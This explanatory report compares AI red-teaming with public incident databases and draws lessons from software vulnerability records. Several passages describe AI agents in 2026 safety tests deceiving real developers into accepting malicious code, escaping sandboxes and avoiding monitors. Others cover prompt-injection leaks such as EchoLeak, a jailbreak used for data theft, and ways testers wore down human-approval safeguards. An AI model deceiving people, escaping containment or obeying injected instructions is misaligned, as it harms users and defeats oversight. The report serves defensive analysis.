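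An entry names the AI system and its alleged developer, deployer and victims. Most entries contain little else, and *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* notes that the database's finer categories remain underused. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident timeline* covers every entry because a language model sorts them. The timeline's percentages are probably rough, since models did badly on some of OWASP's categories.

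The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is larger and almost fully automatic. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label about 1,000 AI-related events a day as incidents (where harm occurred), hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) or unrelated. The models check these labels against the individual articles, write a summary, and look for earlier entries on the same event. The public can't submit cases yet, but the OECD is developing a way for them to.

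In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,500 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AIID. Much of the difference comes from what the monitor counts. Its hazards include a former OpenAI researcher's warning that AI could wipe out up to $500 trillion in asset values, and an announcement that Nvidia and SpaceX plan to put a data centre in orbit. One entry covers both an attack on the Canadian government and a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network. Another entry from the same day appears to cover the same attack.

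MITRE's ATLAS catalogue is much smaller and more technical. Organisations submit case studies of attacks on AI systems to it. Trend Micro described its submission as one of only 31 accepted since 2020. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 42 for November 2025, and EC-Council counted 57. A case study doesn't have to involve a victim. Trend Micro's came from the company's research and describes a path an attacker could take through cloud software to reach AI systems.

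MITRE also started a confidential incident-sharing scheme in 2024. In IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* (2024), MITRE's Christina Liaghati said it would help meet the need for data on how AI systems are "attacked in the wild". Anyone can submit an incident, but only a community of collaborators receives the anonymised data, according to Dark Reading's *MITRE launches AI incident sharing initiative*. Companies may share more on these terms, but the scheme does little to help a buyer who wants to look up a product.

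### Harm outside the product

Daniel Atherton, an editor of the AIID, regularly sorts its new entries by theme. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, covered the 109 entries added from February to April, and Atherton's next roundup covered the 148 added from May to July. The table combines some of the smaller themes:

| Theme | February–April | May–July |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 22 | 27 |
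| Political misinformation and influence | 16 | 25 |
| Errors in legal, news and other formal records | 10 | 19 |
| Robots, vehicles and medical devices | 7 | 18 |
| Fake sexual images and sexual harassment | 11 | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 9 | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 |
| Public authorities and civil rights | 7 | 8 |
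| Other | 3 | 5 |

In many of these cases, the AI product did what its user wanted and somebody else suffered. A red team can show that a video generator will imitate a celebrity, but it would not have learned that a woman in Guelph, Ontario, reportedly lost $14,000 to a cryptocurrency scam that used a fake video of the YouTube star MrBeast. In other cases, an authorised user misused a working product. Recent AIID entries describe several police officers who used automated licence-plate readers to track their partners, a problem that a tester imitating an outside hacker would not find.

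Some harm also develops too slowly for a typical audit. Microsoft's testers played users in distress, but several people who died by suicide had confided in a chatbot over thousands of messages. A team with a week to test a product would struggle to reproduce conversations that long.

Atherton warns that the totals in the table partly reflect what he was researching at the time. They therefore don't measure how often incidents happen. For example, after news of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election, he searched local coverage for earlier cases and added a cluster of entries from one small country. A similar search elsewhere might have found just as many.

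The AI Incident Database overlaps little with red teaming, much of which takes place before release. Only 2% of the incidents in the database happened before deployment, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*.

### What attackers do

The same tracker classifies 51% of the incidents as intentional. Of the 426 incidents it categorizes as malicious use, 329 involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The attackers in the public record mostly use AI products to attack people, rather than attacking the products themselves as red teams mostly do.

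Only 23 of the 257 entries in Atherton's two roundups fall under agents and cybersecurity. Some were accidents, such as a coding agent deleting a company's production database. The deliberate attacks included password-stealing add-ons for the agent OpenClaw and a jailbreak of Claude that reportedly helped someone steal Mexican government data. There is no sign in the entries that attackers needed gradient-based methods, which fits the Microsoft team's experience that basic attacks often work.

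Incident databases can miss prompt injection attacks, so they don't show that red teams spend too much time on them. A user whose assistant leaks an email through an image link may never find out, whereas victims of a deepfake scam notice that their money is gone, and many tell the police or a journalist. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that attackers don't disclose what they do and that failed attacks go unreported. They couldn't determine from public data whether AI-related cyberattacks or deepfake scams were becoming more harmful relative to the number of people exposed.

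The best way to check how well red teaming predicts attacks would be to see which red-team findings attackers later exploited. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites a related study by Rao and colleagues (2025), which used incident data to look for gaps between the risks that developers assumed and the harm that occurred. That comparison can't show how well red teaming predicts attacks, because it uses developers' assumptions rather than weaknesses that testers demonstrated.

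### One kind of leak, two kinds of record

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that worked much like the email assistant's leak. An attacker could make Copilot reveal private data by sending an email with hidden instructions, even if the user did nothing. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) examines the causes of the Copilot leak using public information. That information showed that an outsider could put text in the mailbox, and that the software around the model stopped neither the malicious input nor the leak. It didn't show whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for the user's, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, an investigator would need logs of each component's inputs and outputs, the model's reasoning, and documentation of Copilot's defences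 before and after the fix. Public incident databases don't collect this material, but a red team with access to the product can get much of it by repeating the attack.

Prompt injection also appears in the AIID. Much like the job applicant in David C's example, someone hid instructions in a petition to a Brazilian labour court in May 2026, reportedly to manipulate an AI tool called Galileu. The same month, a user of the social network X reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. An audit could have found that the bot obeyed such prompts, but it would not have involved a real theft.

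| | Red-team finding | Public incident record |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Usually only possible | Usually actual, but often only alleged |
| Cause | Testers can repeat the attack and change one thing at a time | Investigators often have only news reports |
| Rate | Successes per attempt, if testers logged their failures | Seldom known, because nobody publishes the number of uses |
| What is missing | Products and attacks that nobody tested | Harm that nobody noticed or reported |
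| Delay | The developer may know within days, but the public may never hear | From days to years |

Ezell and colleagues describe a method for inferring the causes of AI incidents from public reports, which Pittaras and McGregor proposed in 2022 and the AIID adopted. In one case, the method yielded "distributional bias" as the cause of a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities. With more information, an investigator might have learned whether the developer's instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers were to blame, which would suggest a specific repair.

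Broad labels can also hide differences between incidents. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example from Paeth and colleagues in which an autonomous vehicle had two accidents, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. A database might record both as collisions with the same technical cause. In 2024, Mylius used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. This saves time, but it can't recover details missing from the reports.

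### More incidents or more use?

If recorded incidents double in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, but more people may also have used it, or journalists may have paid more attention. In AIM's data, for example, the number of incidents has risen, but incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and use separately. They tried this on conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. The number of AIM entries that met their definition of harm rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

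The AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Three of those 12 were reports of safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers, so some of the apparent rise in incidents came from red-team findings.

The researchers then made their own estimates, mostly from figures that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
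| Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, harmful responses became more common overall but less common per conversation. The figures are rough because they apply ChatGPT's rates to every chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues estimated a roughly 59% chance that use rose while harm per conversation fell, and about a 10% chance that both rose. The remaining 32% was for the possibility that the data couldn't settle the question.

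The estimate also shows that incident databases can't measure harm that doesn't make the news. They contained a handful of individual tragedies, but millions of conversations may have gone badly without being reported. Surveys and companies' own data are much better suited to measuring this kind of harm.

### Late entries

Some incidents reach a database within days, but others take years. In September 2026, the AIID added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant arrested in October 2022. Counting incidents by date of entry would therefore place this 2022 case in 2026.

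AIM has a different problem with time because it collects articles about an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event, so a lawsuit or official report months afterwards can create a second entry. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), for example, is dated September, although the break-ins it describes took place between April and July.

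Delay also makes causes harder to establish, because companies delete logs. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. An investigator who heard about an accident three months later might have found that the logs had been deleted.

### When tests became incidents

In the summer of 2026, several safety tests caused incidents themselves. The AI Incident Database (AIID)'s *Incident 1633* describes cybersecurity tests at UK AISI in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, many of which were reportedly deceptive attempts to get real developers to accept malicious code. The institute contained the activity and found no resulting harm. Its full published technical report, linked from the AIID entry, gives readers much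 better evidence than a news story usually does.

The victims of such incidents may not notice them. Anthropic's first search found break-ins at three organisations, two of which said they had not detected the activity, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. A database built on victims' reports would have missed those two break-ins. OpenAI also had to reconstruct earlier incidents from old logs, according to a Reuters report carried by CTech.

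Comparing the incidents pointed to a possible common cause. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026) cites a CNBC report that incidents at all three companies involved Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests models' hacking abilities. Configuration weaknesses in the affected tests had reportedly given the models a way out of the test environments. A shared vendor is weak evidence of a common cause by itself, but the reported weaknesses make one more plausible and are a reason to check Irregular's tests for other companies too.

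### Tens of thousands of incidents

On 26 September 2026, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That figure counts something very different from the AIID's incident numbers, which had reached about 1697 that week, so the gap between them doesn't show that the AIID missed nearly everything.

Mills's unnamed sources counted cases in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as getting around a safeguard or trying to avoid a monitor. Some happened in real use and others in internal tests, including tests where the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. The count includes failed attempts, and most of the cases are not known to have caused harm. A red team would therefore record many of them as findings or unsuccessful attacks.

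The total also depends on how much a company tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox, a sealed test environment, in 1.5% of runs in which it couldn't complete the task any other way. At that rate, a company would record about 15,000 attempts in a million such runs but only about 15 in a thousand.

The databases also group events into incidents. The AIID counts the 19 actions in UK AISI's tests as a single incident, and it files later cases with the same cause, harm and system as "variants" of the first. Grouping might reduce tens of thousands of episodes to a few hundred incidents, or fewer.

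Even so, the public record probably misses a lot. If there were 30,000 episodes and only 1% were separate incidents with harm or near harm, that would be 300 incidents, compared with the 11 entries on agents and cybersecurity that the AIID added from May to July. Another count also suggests that the AIID covers only part of the problem. According to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), the Loss of Control Observatory, which has UK government funding, counted over 300 reported incidents for July, nearly twice June's total. That count includes cases where systems lied or ignored instructions, so many of them may be too minor for the AIID.

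### What companies must report

Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps, but the laws are narrow. Mengesha and colleagues describe the position as of May 2026:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, to the EU AI Office |
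| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier AI developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier AI developers | Much the same as in California |

They found no other jurisdiction that required or even encouraged reports of AI incidents in particular. The EU's definition of a serious incident also leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

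If the email assistant leaked a customer's message, its maker probably wouldn't have to report it under any of these laws, because the company isn't a frontier developer and an office email tool is unlikely to count as high-risk. The break-ins during the summer's tests are closer to what the American laws cover, but those laws probably don't cover most of the tens of thousands of episodes at the labs, since they caused no known harm.

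Reports that companies do file may also stay private. Companies' reports under EU rules go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them, and the two American laws don't require public disclosure either. Mengesha and colleagues therefore expect current and forthcoming rules to add little to the public data.

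## What has software security learned from pooling findings?

Software companies have pooled their security findings in public since 1999, when MITRE launched the CVE list. One pattern in this longer record changed how large companies write programs, and many of its statistics misled the people who used them.

Each CVE entry covers one vulnerability, and CWE supplies a code for the type of mistake behind it, such as CWE-79 for cross-site scripting or CWE-89 for SQL injection. These codes let an analyst count the same type of mistake across unrelated products. Cisco Talos' *Patch, Track, Repeat* counted 48,196 CVEs in 2025. Roughly 10,000 of them, about a fifth, were cross-site scripting, SQL injection or unsafe unpacking of data.

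Choosing the type takes judgement. The US government's National Vulnerability Database checks a sample of the types that outside organisations assign. In July 2026, *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/10/2026* (2026) showed that its analysts at NIST agreed with the security firm VulnCheck on only 59.5% of a sample of about 40. The analysts often thought a more specific type would fit better. In one case, VulnCheck chose cross-site scripting and NIST chose SQL injection. Such disagreements matter less when an analyst combines related types into a large group, because a bug filed under the wrong type may still be in the right group.

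### Seventy percent of serious bugs

The most influential of these groups is memory-safety errors. Programs in C and C++ manage memory directly, so a small mistake can make a program write past the end of the space it reserved or keep using space it has already released (a "use-after-free" error). Attackers can sometimes use such a mistake to take control of the machine.

Microsoft's security response centre has assessed every reported vulnerability in the company's products since 2004. Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) reported that about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company assigned a CVE each year were memory-safety errors. Chromium's *Memory safety* reports the same share among 912 high- or critical-severity bugs since 2015 in Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser. Half of those memory-safety errors were use-after-free bugs.

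A report on any one of these bugs would have recommended fixing a few lines of code. The pooled records showed that such fixes weren't enough. Chromium's bugs were spread evenly across its code, so the project couldn't solve the problem by repairing one bad component. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) reported that the share of such bugs had barely changed in more than a decade, even though developers had training, detailed guidance and powerful tools for finding bugs.

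The constant share showed that memory errors weren't going away by themselves. It doesn't prove that the tools had failed, because tools that halved every kind of bug would leave all the shares unchanged. Microsoft proposed using languages that prevent programmers from making these errors, such as C#, or Rust where developers need the speed of C++. By 2024, the White House was also urging the industry to adopt memory-safe languages, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

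### What happened when Android changed languages

Around 2019, Android's developers began writing new code in memory-safe languages while leaving most of the old code in place. The table combines figures from Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024) and Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025).

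| Year | Memory-safety share of Android vulnerabilities | Number of memory-safety vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36 (projected from 27 by September) |
| 2025 | Below 20% | No figure |

The counts are useful because the share of memory-safety flaws could also have fallen if other flaws had become more common. Based on the figures, other flaws did increase, from about 70 to about 114, but the 84% fall in memory-safety flaws accounts for most of the change in share.

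They fell even though most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages. Google explains this by the way flaws disappear from code as people find and fix them:

share of flaws remaining after t years = e^(−t / average lifetime)

If flaws last 2.5 years on average, about 14% of them remain after five years, so new code has about 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. With the longer lifetimes in a 2022 study of open-source software, the factor is 3.4. Rewriting old code would therefore have removed relatively few flaws for the effort, whereas changing the language of new code stopped the main source of new flaws. Researchers can measure lifetimes only for flaws that somebody eventually finds, so old code may have more flaws than the formula suggests.

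The new languages account for only part of the improvement, since Google was also making its older code safer. Comparing Rust with C and C++ gives more direct evidence. Vander Stoep reports that about 5 million lines of Android's Rust code had one potential memory-safety flaw, which developers caught before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code.

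One flaw is a tiny sample, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval, about 1.1 per million lines, is about 900 times lower than the older figure. People have also had less time to find flaws in the Rust code, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Using Rust didn't slow developers down either. They spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ ones, and undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

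### Flaws that came back

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is available. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for such flaws, compared each year's zero-days with older vulnerabilities. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, found that 25% of those detected in 2020 were closely related to publicly known flaws. For the first half of 2022, Stone (2022) counted at least nine such zero-days out of 18. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reports 17 out of 41 for the whole year.

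Many of these attacks worked because an earlier repair was incomplete. In an iPhone component, developers had added a check for sizes that were too large but not for sizes that were too small. In Windows, developers had blocked the route used in a demonstration attack but hadn't corrected the fault itself, so attackers found another route. WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari browser, had a flaw that developers fixed in 2013 and accidentally restored in 2016. Attackers were exploiting it in 2022.

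Each variant usually gets its own CVE number, so it counts as a new problem unless somebody compares it with earlier records and recognises it as an old one. Stone recommends looking for the root cause of each flaw, searching for the same mistake elsewhere, and checking the proposed patch against the root cause rather than only the demonstrated attack. Google calls a patch complete only if it is correct, meaning nobody can exploit the flaw any longer, and comprehensive, meaning developers have applied it everywhere the flaw occurs.

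Google notes that defenders may have become better at recognising variants, or at catching attacks that use them, so the rise from 25% to 41% doesn't necessarily mean that patches got worse. If attacks that resemble old ones are easier to detect, variants will also be overrepresented among known zero-days.

Even a complete patch doesn't protect users until it reaches the product they use. In July 2022, a researcher told Android's security team about a flaw in the software for ARM's Mali graphics chip. ARM released a fix in October, and Google found attackers exploiting the flaw in November, but Android didn't include the fix until April 2023. Between October and April, anyone who checked only ARM's records would have thought the problem was solved.

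### Twenty-three audits read together

Most pooled vulnerability records contain little about the audits behind them. The security firm Trail of Bits had the full reports of its own audits of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. In *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (2019), Groce, Feist and colleagues reread 23 of these reports, corrected inconsistent categories, and compared all 246 findings by severity and how hard they were to exploit.

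Trail of Bits' *246 Findings From our Smart Contract Audits* (2019) reports that the most common problem was failure to check input properly, which accounted for 36% of the findings. It was also the most common problem in 15 of the firm's audits of other software, at 53%. These results contradicted what many people in the field expected. The best-known flaw in smart contracts was reentrancy, in which a contract calls an outside program before updating its own records, and that program calls back to exploit the out-of-date information. Reentrancy had made the DAO attack possible, but it accounted for only four of the 246 findings, none of them both severe and easy to exploit.

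The average audit had only ten findings, too few to compare types of flaw. By pooling all 246, Groce and colleagues found that the most common type, flaws in input checking, wasn't the most dangerous. Only 11% of these were both severe and easy to exploit, compared with 25% of the flaws in access control, which determines who may do what.

Pooling audits also let researchers check whether developers' own tests had helped. Contracts with extensive unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately, averaged 11.1 findings, and contracts with weak unit tests averaged 11. The comparison covers too few audits to rule out a modest benefit, but it gives developers little reason to rely on unit tests for security.

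The researchers also estimated that automated tools could eventually detect 21 of the 27 findings that were both severe and easy to exploit, but only about half of all findings. This was an optimistic judgement about future tools. In the reports, the auditors credited a tool with just four findings. To check the estimate, an independent team assessed 393 findings from 37 audits by two rival firms. It judged that tools could detect 51% of one firm's findings and 52% of the other's, but the mix of flaw types differed a lot between firms. The conclusion about tools therefore has better support than the ranking of flaws.

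Although reentrancy rarely appears in the audit reports, Groce and colleagues cite Perez and Livshits's analysis of real attacks, in which it accounted for over 65% of exploits. The contracts in that analysis were very different from the audited ones. Developers who pay for an audit may already know to avoid the most famous flaw, which would explain why their auditors rarely report it.

### What vulnerability counts measure

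Someone who has only a public database, and not the audits behind it, can draw badly wrong conclusions. In *Buying Into the Bias*, Christey and Martin (2013), who each helped run a large vulnerability database, argue that most statistical analyses of such data are seriously flawed. They describe four sources of bias: what researchers choose to examine, what they publish, how databases divide flaws into entries, and how people judge each flaw's severity.

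A single researcher's interests can affect the total number of published flaws. In August 2008, one researcher with a simple method for finding symlink flaws, which let an attacker trick a program into using the wrong file, caused a large spike in reports of them. Another researcher had published many flaws in industrial control systems but stopped to keep them as an advantage for a new business. The number of published flaws could therefore fall without the systems becoming safer.

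Cataloguing habits can have just as large an effect. Christey and Martin point out that one database may list ten flaws under a single number while another numbers each flaw separately. Suppose a product has ten symlink flaws and ten cross-site scripting flaws. If a database numbers all of them separately, symlink flaws make up 50% of the entries. If it groups only the symlink flaws into one entry, their share falls to 9% (1 of 11).

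*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports a marked rise in exploited CVEs from 2024 onwards. The rise began at about the same time as several firms started assigning CVE numbers on a large scale to flaws in plugins for WordPress, the website software. Some of the apparent increase in attacks may therefore reflect more flaws receiving CVE numbers.

Even an accurate count can be hard to interpret. The number of detected zero-days fell from 69 in 2021 to 41 in 2022. Google thinks there may have been fewer exploitable bugs, but also that attackers may have found simpler methods that worked just as well. Better security can raise the number, because attackers need new zero-days when their old ones are fixed quickly.

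The case for memory-safe languages stands up well to these objections. Microsoft and Chromium reached the same 70% figure with different products and different people cataloguing the flaws, and memory errors declined after Android began writing new code in memory-safe languages. But the 70% figure applies to products with a lot of C and C++ code. In Talos's count of all CVEs, two of the three most common types were flaws typical of websites.

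### Many flaws, few attacks

In the first half of 2026, the number of new CVEs rose 45% from the previous six months. Garrity of VulnCheck links the increase to AI-assisted discovery. The number of flaws with their first evidence of exploitation rose only 10%, to 495. That equals 1.4% of the number of new CVEs, down from 1.9% a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). The ratio was 2.7% in the second half of 2023.

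The share has thus been small but has varied. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, much the same number as in 2024 and 2025. The number of known flaws grew without a matching increase in early attacks.

Many of the 495 flaws were old, so the 1.4% isn't the chance that attackers will exploit a new flaw. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025* reports that by the end of 2025, attackers had exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published that year, or about 1%. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 exploited flaws to its list in 2025, so roughly half must have been published earlier. It will probably add some flaws from early 2026 to the list later.

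Flaws found with AI have followed the same pattern so far. Garrity traced 1,061 of them and found evidence that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. Attackers don't announce their methods, so all these exploitation figures are minimums.

The few vulnerabilities that attackers exploit can still cause a lot of damage. According to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of the data breaches that Verizon studied, more than by any other route. So a long list of findings is a poor measure of danger unless someone can identify the few that attackers are likely to use.

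### Why add testers instead of time?

Many companies run bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on the platform HackerOne. The number of bugs found rose slightly faster than the number of researchers:

bugs found ∝ (number of researchers)^1.10

Doubling the number of researchers was associated with about 2.14 times as many bugs, but each researcher usually found only a limited number in any one programme.

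Researchers had a financial reason to move between programmes. Within one programme, a researcher's total rewards rose with each additional bug found, but the chance of finding that many fell faster. By Maillart and colleagues' formulas, the expected payoff at a researcher's twentieth bug in a single programme was only about a quarter of that at the first. When bugs were counted across all programmes, the expected payoff at the twentieth was nearly 80% higher than at the first. Researchers did tend to switch, and existing programmes received fewer reports when new ones opened.

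Maillart and colleagues favour the explanation that testers differ in skills and ways of thinking. Suppose a product has 100 flaws and each tester can recognise 30 of them. One tester will never find more than 30, however long the test lasts. Five testers with independent abilities can together recognise about 83, since the chance that all five would miss a given flaw is 0.7^5, or about 17%. If all five had the same training and used the same tools, the gain would be much smaller.

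The bounty data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Maillart and colleagues couldn't measure how long anyone spent searching, so they couldn't compare five testers working for a week with one working for five weeks. Researchers may have left programmes because others paid better, rather than because they had run out of ideas. A product with many easy bugs may also attract more researchers, which would produce the same link between the number of researchers and the number of bugs found.

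### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Two teams that test the same software separately can find more flaws than one, and the overlap between their results gives an estimate of how many flaws both missed. The method, capture–recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

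Suppose that one team finds 30 flaws in the email assistant and another finds 20, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, its 20 flaws imply a total of 50:

estimated total = (first team's flaws × second team's flaws) ÷ flaws in common = 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50

Together, the teams found 38 different flaws (30 + 20 − 12), so an estimated 12 remain undiscovered. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the total could plausibly range from roughly 38 to just over 60 through chance alone.

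The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy for a given team to find. The second assumption is rarely true. Suppose that the assistant actually has 100 flaws, of which 20 are easy to find and 80 are hard:

| | Flaws | First team finds | Second team finds | Both find, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 18 (90%) | 12 (60%) | 10.8 |
| Hard | 80 | 12 (15%) | 8 (10%) | 1.2 |
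| All | 100 | 30 | 20 | 12 |

The totals are again 30, 20 and 12, so the formula gives 50, but 62 flaws remain unseen rather than 12. The easy flaws make up most of the overlap, which makes both teams look more thorough than they are. An analyst could get the right answer by sorting the flaws by difficulty beforehand and estimating each group separately (18 × 12 ÷ 10.8 = 20, and 12 × 8 ÷ 1.2 = 80), but in practice nobody knows how hard an undiscovered flaw is to find.

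The estimate can also be too high, because two teams will find few of the same problems if one concentrates on permissions and the other on harmful content.

Google reports that attackers and researchers increasingly find the same zero-day flaws, although it can't measure how often. This could mean that few exploitable flaws are left, but Google adds that people get similar ideas from reading the same published research, which would increase the overlap even if many flaws remained.

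### Which lessons carry over to AI?

Indirect prompt injection, like memory-safety errors, recurs across products mainly because of the technology developers build on, rather than their carelessness. C lets a program write to memory it shouldn't, and a language model can't reliably separate instructions from data. Incomplete fixes are a familiar problem in AI too, since an agent that has learned to resist one wording of an attack may fail against another that uses the same trick.

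Repairs to language models are harder to check than patches to ordinary software, where a tester can often confirm that a patch blocks an attack by running the attack once. A language model's answers vary randomly from run to run, so even a long series of failed attacks can't show that a repair is correct in Google's strict sense.

Randomness also makes capture–recapture less reliable. Both teams can easily find a failure that appears in half of all conversations, but they will probably miss one that appears in one conversation in 10,000. AI products are therefore likely to have the mixture of easy-to-find and hard-to-find flaws that makes the estimate too low. The teams would also have to agree on when two attacks exploit the same flaw, which is harder for a model's behaviour than for a line of code.

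People can also disagree about whether an AI failure is a failure. Writing past the end of reserved memory is always a mistake, but reasonable people may differ over whether a chatbot gave bad advice to a grieving user. Software companies have disputes too, but the one over the Mali flaw was about who should repair it. Android's team at first marked the flaw "Won't Fix" because it considered the problem specific to certain devices, and ARM was able to fix it.

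The biggest difference is that some of AI's weaknesses cannot be patched. Android's memory errors declined because developers stopped adding new ones and gradually fixed the old ones. AI developers have no equivalent of Rust for preventing prompt injection, and a new model may bring back a failure that they had trained its predecessor to avoid.

For now, AI developers are closer to where browser developers were before they had safer languages. Chromium's developers long assumed that their code would contain memory errors, so they ran it in sandboxes to limit the damage. They say that this kept them only just ahead of attackers, and that further isolation is becoming impractical because each separate process uses more of the device's resources. Restricting an AI agent has drawbacks too. An email assistant that can't send anything without approval is safer, but its user has to read every message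 before it goes out.

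## How can an organisation turn many audits into fixes for all its products?

Android's developers reduced memory errors mainly by changing how they wrote new code, rather than by repairing one bug at a time. A company with many AI products can sometimes do something similar by correcting a component that several of them share. To get from separate audits to that correction, it needs a routine:

1. Record every finding in one format, along with the attacks that failed.
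2. Group the findings by weakness.
3. Search the other products for the same fault.
4. Fix the fault in whatever the products share.
5. Add a regression test, which developers rerun after every change to check that an old fault hasn't returned.
6. Track how often fixed faults come back.

### Twelve assistants and one leak

Suppose a company runs twelve AI assistants. Its red team has audited six and found the same leak in three. Hidden instructions make the assistant put private data in an image link, as in the attacks NVIDIA described. The testers described the problem differently in each report but entered the same value in the weakness field, so an analyst can find all three reports with one search.

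The records also include failed attacks. Two of the other audited assistants resisted this attack, and nobody tried it on the sixth. The company has seven assistants left to check, the sixth and the six that nobody has audited. If the testers had recorded only their successes, the company would also have to check the two that resisted, for a total of nine.

All three leaking assistants use the same library to display their answers. One of the two that resisted the attack uses it too, but its developers had set it to load images only from approved websites. This suggests that the three leaked because the library loaded images from unapproved websites, and that the same setting would fix them.

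The testers try the attack on the seven unchecked assistants. Four leak, and all four use the library with its original settings. The other three use different software and don't leak. The company then changes the library's default to load images only from approved sites, and all eight assistants that use the library install the new version. When the testers repeat the attack, none of the seven leaks.

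Suppose that a separate patch takes five days of work, that changing the library takes ten, and that installing and checking the new version takes one day per assistant. Leaving out the time spent searching, the two approaches compare as follows:

| | Three separate patches | One change to the library |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 15 days | 18 days |
| Leaking assistants fixed | 3 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Next assistant built on the library | Leaks unless its developers change the setting | Doesn't leak this way by default |

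Patching all seven separately would take 35 days.

The shared fix has drawbacks. A mistake in the new version would affect eight assistants at once, and an assistant that needs to show pictures from customers' websites might stop working properly. An attacker may also find another way to get data out. If the leaks had unrelated causes, the new library would fix only some of them, so the company should test for a common cause before it pays for the change.

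### Knowing what each product contains

The search is much faster if the company already knows which assistants use the library. Microsoft advises companies to keep a list of components, called a software bill of materials, for every agent in use. The list should cover plugins, MCP servers, prompt templates and tool descriptions as well as code. Microsoft also recommends locking the version of each outside tool description and watching for changes.

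A list of components won't reveal a mistake that several teams made separately. Flaws in human approval are a good example. Microsoft's testers got past this safeguard more consistently than any other. They wore users down with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to need review. Some agents also decided when to ask for approval, so testers could manipulate them into not asking.

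A company with this problem can create a shared layer. It could build one approval screen for all its agents and, as Microsoft advises, base the description of each action on the agent's actual tool calls rather than the agent's own account of them. Later improvements to the screen would reach every agent that uses it.

### Turning a finding into a test

Lessons from red teaming "tend to stay locked inside individual engagement reports", according to Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026). RAMPART, a free tool Microsoft released in May 2026, lets engineers turn a finding into a test that runs whenever they change the product's code. The test presents an AI agent with a situation, such as an email with hidden instructions, then returns a pass or fail based on what the agent did.

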